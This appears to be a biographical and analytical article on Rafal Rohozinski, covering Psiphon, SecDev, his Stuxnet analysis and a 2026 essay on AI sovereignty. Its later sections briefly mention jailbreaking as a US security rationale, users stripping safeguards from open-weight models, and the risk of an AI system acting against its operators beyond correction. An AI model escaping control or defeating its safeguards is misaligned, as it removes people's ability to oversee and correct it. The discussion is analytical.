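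Rohozinski was chief executive of both Psiphon and SecDev from 2009 to 2012, according to SecDev, and the Ottawa Citizen profile confirms that he held both posts in January 2010. SecDev credits him with making Psiphon profitable but gives no financial figures. By 2014 Psiphon's chief executive was Kathuria, who had previously worked on internet distribution for broadcasters (IGF, *Karl Kathuria*). An undated company page, Psiphon's *Keitä me olemme*, names Hull as president. Rohozinski's World Economic Forum profile calls him a former Psiphon board member but doesn't say when he left. So most of Psiphon's growth came after he stopped running it.

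In October 2026, Psiphon said it was planning to leave Canada if Parliament passed Bill C-22, which would require service providers to make secret changes to their systems so that police and the security service could monitor communications. Psiphon argues that these changes would compromise the features that protect its users, according to TechRadar's *Canada's Bill C-22 could drive out a tool 20 million people use*. By 22 October, the bill had passed the House of Commons and was before the Senate, according to Mullin (2026) in *Canadians Are Running Out Of Time To Oppose The Dangerous C-22 Surveillance Bill*.

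### Should researchers also sell to governments?

Rohozinski made his case for combining these roles in Help Net Security's *Q&A*. He argued that governments were going to police the internet anyway, that researchers "can't simply be bystanders", and that a company could offer police useful tools that didn't depend on censorship or unnecessary surveillance. If nobody who cared about openness supplied such tools, the police would presumably buy from someone else.

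Deibert's argument was more about money. Foundations, mainly the Open Society Institute, had paid for the first Psiphon, but dozens of similar projects were competing for the same grants. A business could pay for further development. Some of the money did return to research, as SecDev and Psiphon funded internships and fellowships at the Citizen Lab, where Greg Walton was a "SecDev Fellow" during the GhostNet investigation. *Statement of Ronald J Deibert* (Deibert, 2021) still listed Psiphon Inc. among the lab's funders.

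A company can also act quickly. When Iran restricted Facebook and Twitter after the 2009 election, Psiphon could offer protesters a working service within days or weeks, whereas a research project would mostly have been limited to documenting the blocking.

There doesn't seem to be any published criticism of Rohozinski by name on this point, but it is easy to make a case against the overlapping roles. If a finding had embarrassed one of the companies, most people at the Toronto end of the partnership would have had a stake in it. According to the biographies in *Citizen Lab Describes Espionage 2.0* (2010), Deibert was also a vice-president of Psiphon and a principal of SecDev, and Villeneuve held posts at both companies and the lab. A biography in Eurozine adds that Rohozinski chaired the lab's advisory council.

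The record mostly counts against the concern that Deibert and Rohozinski exaggerated censorship because they sold a way around it. In 2010 they predicted that blocking would become rarer, which did not help sell Psiphon. They expected subtler controls instead, and that prediction did suit SecDev, whose business was analysis. Both men also listed their company posts openly.

Government money is a more serious problem. When asked in January 2007 whether the US government might sponsor Psiphon, Deibert said the project couldn't accept because "our credibility would suffer in the human rights community". The following year the new company took grants that came partly from the US State Department, and by 2011 it was working for the Broadcasting Board of Governors. The Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances, now covers the cost of users in repressive countries from whom Psiphon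 can't make money. It awarded $18.54 million for 2024 and $5.87 million for 2025. The change of policy may well have been right, since it's difficult to see who else would pay for those users, but Deibert's objection applies to the company too.

The risk to people in the field seems greater still. The ONI relied on volunteers in authoritarian countries and, as Rohozinski told Help Net Security, sometimes on officials involved in the censorship itself. These people were already in danger, and a link to a firm that also worked for American defence agencies would have given a security service an easy excuse to call them spies. SecDev doesn't date its military contracts, so the extent of their overlap with the ONI's testing is uncertain. But it says its intelligence partnership with Palantir and the American, British and Canadian governments began in 2009, five years before the ONI ended. There's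 no evidence that anyone came to harm because of this.

SecDev evidently saw some of the difficulty, since it created the Foundation in 2011 to separate its commercial business from its work for vulnerable people online. The separation is incomplete, because in Bangladesh the company, rather than the Foundation, took on training both civil society groups and police.

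## Fellowships at IISS and CIGI, and his arguments on cyber war and AI

While running SecDev, Rohozinski held senior fellowships at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). The IISS journal *Survival* published his article on cyber war in 2011, and CIGI published his essay on AI in 2026. Both make specific, checkable claims that go well beyond what his own investigations could show.

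### The fellowships

Neither fellowship has a clear start date. Rohozinski probably joined IISS between early 2011, when his author note in *Survival* mentioned a post at the University of Toronto's Munk School but none at IISS, and 2018, when CYBERSEC Forum listed him as an IISS senior fellow. A biography on the website of Cnam, a French higher-education institution, describes him as a "Consulting Senior Fellow" in the IISS programme on cyber, space and future conflict until February 2019. He was a CIGI fellow by August 2025 and still one in mid-2026. He may have joined CIGI soon after leaving IISS, but there is a six-year gap between the 2019 and 2025 dates.

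A senior fellow of this kind is usually an outside expert who writes and speaks under the institute's name while working elsewhere. Hinton, who wrote *Dual-Use Technologies in the Age of Intangibles*, is a CIGI senior fellow with his own intellectual property firm. CIGI prints a disclaimer under fellows' essays saying that they don't speak for the institute. Rohozinski's fellowship therefore shows that CIGI values his expertise, but doesn't show that it agrees with him.

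According to his CYBERSEC Forum biography, he had also led "track 1.5" talks on cyber security with the Russian government since 2006. In such talks, officials meet informally with outside experts. His Small Wars Journal biography lists him in a similar group on the military use of cyberspace, with American, Russian and Chinese members, but neither biography mentions any results.

### Stuxnet as a patchwork

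In mid-2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that had infected over 60,000 computers, more than half of them in Iran. Its likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Rohozinski and James Farwell, a political consultant who had advised the US Department of Defense, described how the worm worked in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (2011).

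1. The worm reached computers that had no internet connection, apparently on USB sticks.
2. It used four flaws in software that nobody had yet had a chance to fix, along with Siemens' default passwords, to get into the programs that run industrial machinery.
3. It searched for particular devices, made by one Iranian and one Finnish company, that set the speed of electric motors.
4. Over a period of months, it made the centrifuges switch between high and low speeds for which they weren't designed, and it concealed its commands.

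Farwell and Rohozinski called Stuxnet a "Frankenstein patchwork" of code and techniques from the criminal world, though much of the press treated it as a technical marvel. Some criminals had stealthier malware. The two thought Stuxnet mattered because it showed how states could fight online by borrowing criminal tools, which saved money and helped them hide their involvement. Their other main examples were the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, in which networks of hijacked computers run by Russian criminals knocked websites offline. The attacks suited Moscow, and nobody could prove that it had ordered them.

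Later reporting cast doubt on this account of Stuxnet. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in The New York Times that the United States and Israel had developed the worm in a secret programme, which is much closer to the "dedicated, autonomous, advanced research programme" that Farwell and Rohozinski had thought unlikely. They had also cited circumstantial evidence linking the code to Russian freelance programmers, but their article doesn't describe it in any detail. Their wider point about states and criminals fits Estonia and Georgia, although they drew it from those cases.

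They were less sure how well the worm had worked. Security companies had neutralised it within months, but the number of operating centrifuges had fallen by 23% between mid-2009 and mid-2010, and inspectors reported that Iran had stopped feeding uranium into them for a week that November. By later accounts, the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which would be a fifth to a quarter of the 4,000 to 5,000 counted in the article. That seems a substantial but temporary setback, roughly in line with their cautious assessment.

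They thought a cyber attack had advantages over air strikes. It was unlikely to kill civilians and hard to trace. It also "almost certainly" cost less than a single fighter-bomber, though they gave no estimate and admitted that the cost was unclear. The drawbacks were that around 40% of the infections were outside Iran and that an adversary could adapt the code and send it back.

### Was it war?

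The political scientist Thomas Rid gave the best-known sceptical answer in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, Rid argued that an act of war has to be potentially lethal, a means to an end, and political, and that no recorded cyber attack met all three conditions. He classified politically motivated attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all much older than computers, and counted Stuxnet as sabotage.

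The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Farwell and Rohozinski also told readers to ignore the hype, and they observed that states had not treated damage as an armed attack when it was repairable and injured no one. Some scholars have cited the article, inaccurately, as presenting Stuxnet as a military revolution. The two sides differ mainly on what to expect next. Farwell and Rohozinski worried about escalation and a more destructive successor, while Rid later argued that cyber attacks tend to reduce violence because a state can sabotage a plant without bombing it. Rid's label seems better for Stuxnet itself.

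Much of the article dealt with when a cyber attack counts as an "armed attack", a legal question that the label doesn't settle. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack even if no one dies. Farwell and Rohozinski argued that a cyber attack should count if it causes the kind of damage or injury that a conventional attack would. Crashing a plane by disabling air traffic control would qualify. They left open whether taking down a country's financial system would, and expected politics to matter more than law in deciding such cases.

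They also wanted to change the standard of proof. When criminals attack a country through hijacked computers around the world, they argued, the source of the instructions should matter more than the location of the computers. If the instructions came from Russian internet addresses, Russia should bear some responsibility. This fits Rohozinski and Deibert's 2010 call for a convention against tolerating such networks. But it's an awkward position for a co-author of the GhostNet report, which had warned that an operator's apparent address could be a relay. Under a rule based on addresses, anyone could frame Russia by renting or hijacking a server there. The 2010 version is safer, provided that a state becomes responsible only if it fails to act after being told about the network.

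### The argument of *Sovereignty by Download*

By 2026 Rohozinski's main subject was dependence on other countries' AI. His essay for CIGI, *Sovereignty by Download*, came out by 8 June 2026. It uses the terms "open-weight model" and "AI sovereignty". Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on suitable hardware. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use and steer AI systems without depending on terms set by a foreign government or firm.

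The argument has four steps:

1. **American firms rent out centralised models.** Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights and sell access. They have enormous resources: private investment in American AI was about $109 billion in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China.
2. **Chinese laboratories give theirs away.** Users can adapt these models to their own languages and run them without a giant data centre. Researchers in Montreal, for example, trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen further on 20 African languages.
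3. **Washington can withdraw access, even from allies.** American law governs the companies, and a president can change the terms without warning. Rohozinski wrote that allies' capabilities "could be summarily blocked by a tweet".
4. **So allies need models that they control.** Switzerland has already released one, Apertus, which it trained on its national supercomputer.

The first two steps of his argument are broadly right, but the opening example is weaker than it sounds. Rohozinski noted that in April 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, briefly led a ranking of open-weight models, ahead of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but those three are closed models and could not have led that ranking.

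His evidence from cryptocurrency is weaker still. Rohozinski called the growing use of stablecoins in poorer countries the "cleanest evidence" of a break from American dominance. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually against the US dollar. They may help people avoid American banks and sanctions, but they also spread the use of American money.

### The June 2026 order

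Step three was soon tested when the US government sent an order to Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

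The government's official reason was the security risk that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (bypass their safeguards against misuse). Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing.

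Within days of the essay's publication, Washington had done almost exactly what Rohozinski said it could do. The forecast is more impressive because, before lifting the controls altogether, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies while allies had to wait.

The episode is weaker evidence about what allies should do. It lasted 18 days and did not affect Anthropic's other models or those of its competitors. A foreign ministry with a second American supplier could have kept working, though perhaps with a weaker model. The order also wasn't an attempt to extract concessions from allies, the danger the essay stresses most. Still, the government could cut off foreigners again for a different reason.

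Others drew the same lesson as Rohozinski. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist wrote that Canadians had worried about foreign control of their data and infrastructure while overlooking the risk of being locked out of the best models. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* (Gomez 2026), published five days after the order, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere warned against "renting" a country's future from a few providers. Cohere sells models that governments can run themselves, so the warning also promotes its products. Rohozinski has a similar but weaker commercial interest. He leads SecDev's practice on geopolitical and digital risk, and his essay ends with questions for company boards that such a practice could help answer.

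### Download, rent or build?

The essay's title doesn't quite match its conclusion. Downloading a model protects a country from losing access, since nobody can switch off a copy on its own computers. But Rohozinski also wanted governments to be able to trust a model's answers. He argued that a board that uses a Chinese model to assess its supply chain gives up some of its own judgement, as does an ally that uses an American model to assess American sanctions. On that view, a country has to build its own model rather than just download one.

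| Arrangement | Can a foreign government cut it off? | What the user still can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Renting an American model | Yes, within hours | Price, updates and safeguards |
| Downloading a Chinese open-weight model | Not the copy already downloaded | How the developer trained it, and whether there will be a next version |
| Building a model at home | Not the model itself | The supply of advanced chips |

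The last row is the main objection in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. AI depends on a long chain of inputs, from minerals and energy to chips, networks, data and skilled people, and a few countries or firms dominate some of the links. Tanner and colleagues concluded that almost no country could control the whole chain. Attempting to do so could waste public money on systems that perform worse than foreign ones, or help authoritarian governments control their citizens.

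They recommended "managed interdependence" instead. A government would work out what it depends on at each level, fix the weaknesses that it realistically can, find several suppliers, and use common standards so that it can switch between them. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to both institutions, and these companies would lose business if countries built their own systems. The report discloses this and says that donations didn't influence its findings.)

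Rohozinski himself had recently held a similar view. In *Canada's Digital Crossroads*, posted no later than August 2025, he urged Canada to lead through "intelligent interdependence". He didn't explain in the 2026 essay why he had moved to a harder line. The two positions could be compatible if "models they control" meant a reliable fallback for essential services, with foreign models for everything else. That approach is cheaper than competing with Silicon Valley and would have been enough to get through June 2026. In *From Sovereignty to Control*, Zhang (2026) makes the related point that in Canadian cloud computing, who can access a system, and on what conditions, matters more than who owns it or where the servers are.

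A fallback would be worse than what it replaces, because in late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. That gap hardly matters for translating documents or answering citizens' questions, but it matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model. Rohozinski answered that "good enough" systems might outlast better ones that come with conditions, which is plausible as long as the gap remains a matter of months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* includes a scenario in which middle powers never catch up. In that case, owning a "good enough" model would provide much less protection.

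### Will China keep giving models away?

The essay treats openness as China's settled strategy and doesn't discuss whether Beijing might change it. If it did, countries could keep using the copies of the models they already had. But AI models go out of date quickly, so a country that lost access to new releases would fall behind within a year or two.

A later CIGI essay, listed in CIGI's *Sitemap* (2026), says China will keep its models open "for Now". If that's right, it's a reason to treat China as one supplier of models among several.

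### Canada's two percent

Rohozinski called Canada "the cautionary case". He wrote that it has about 10% of the world's top AI researchers but attracts under 2% of AI venture capital. He also wrote that Canada's 2024 budget committed $2 billion over five years to computing, "about two percent of what France committed in a single weekend" (€109 billion).

Two divided by 109 is 1.8%, but that arithmetic leaves out the currency conversion, since the two is in Canadian dollars and the 109 is in euros. At about C$1.50 to the euro, the rate when the two governments made their announcements, C$2 billion was worth €1.3 billion, or 1.2% of the French figure, so on the face of it Canada did even worse than he said.

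The bigger problem is that the comparison mixes public and private money. Canada's sum was public, while President Emmanuel Macron presented France's €109 billion as private investment. Most of it came from abroad, including pledges of €30 to 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment company. France didn't "commit" this money as it would in a budget. A fair comparison would count only public spending in both countries, or include private investment in both.

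The French figure is also a strange model for sovereignty, because much of it was for data centres that foreign investors would pay for. Rohozinski himself warns in his essay that "Hosting is not owning." Canada may well be spending too little, but this comparison isn't evidence of that. Tanner and colleagues are less gloomy. They place Canada among the leaders in data and models, but dependent on others for essentials such as chips.

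### Losing control of the AI itself

When Rohozinski writes about control, he means which government or company sets the terms. AI safety researchers also worry about a different loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop or correct it. The essay doesn't discuss this risk. It warns about unreliable training data and careless use, but as problems for the institutions that rely on AI.

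This affects his recommendation. If many countries build advanced models, many more teams have to make them safe. If they release the weights, as Switzerland did, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. In June 2026 Washington could respond to a suspected jailbreak, wisely or not, by having one company switch off two models. The company could not have switched off copies that users had downloaded and were running themselves. Open weights appeal to a government that fears being cut off for the same reason, so the two kinds of control partly conflict. The risk is probably small for a model like Apertus, but it would grow as open-weight models became more capable.

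One essay isn't enough to show that he dismisses the problem. *Canada's Digital Crossroads* also focuses on foreign control, in this case of online platforms, and in 2026 he spoke about technology and foreign policy on a panel recorded in CIPS's *Canadian Foreign Policy in an Era of Revolutionary Technologies* (2026). His subject for more than two decades has been how states and companies use technology to gain power over people and each other, and an AI system that escapes everyone's control doesn't fit easily into that framework.
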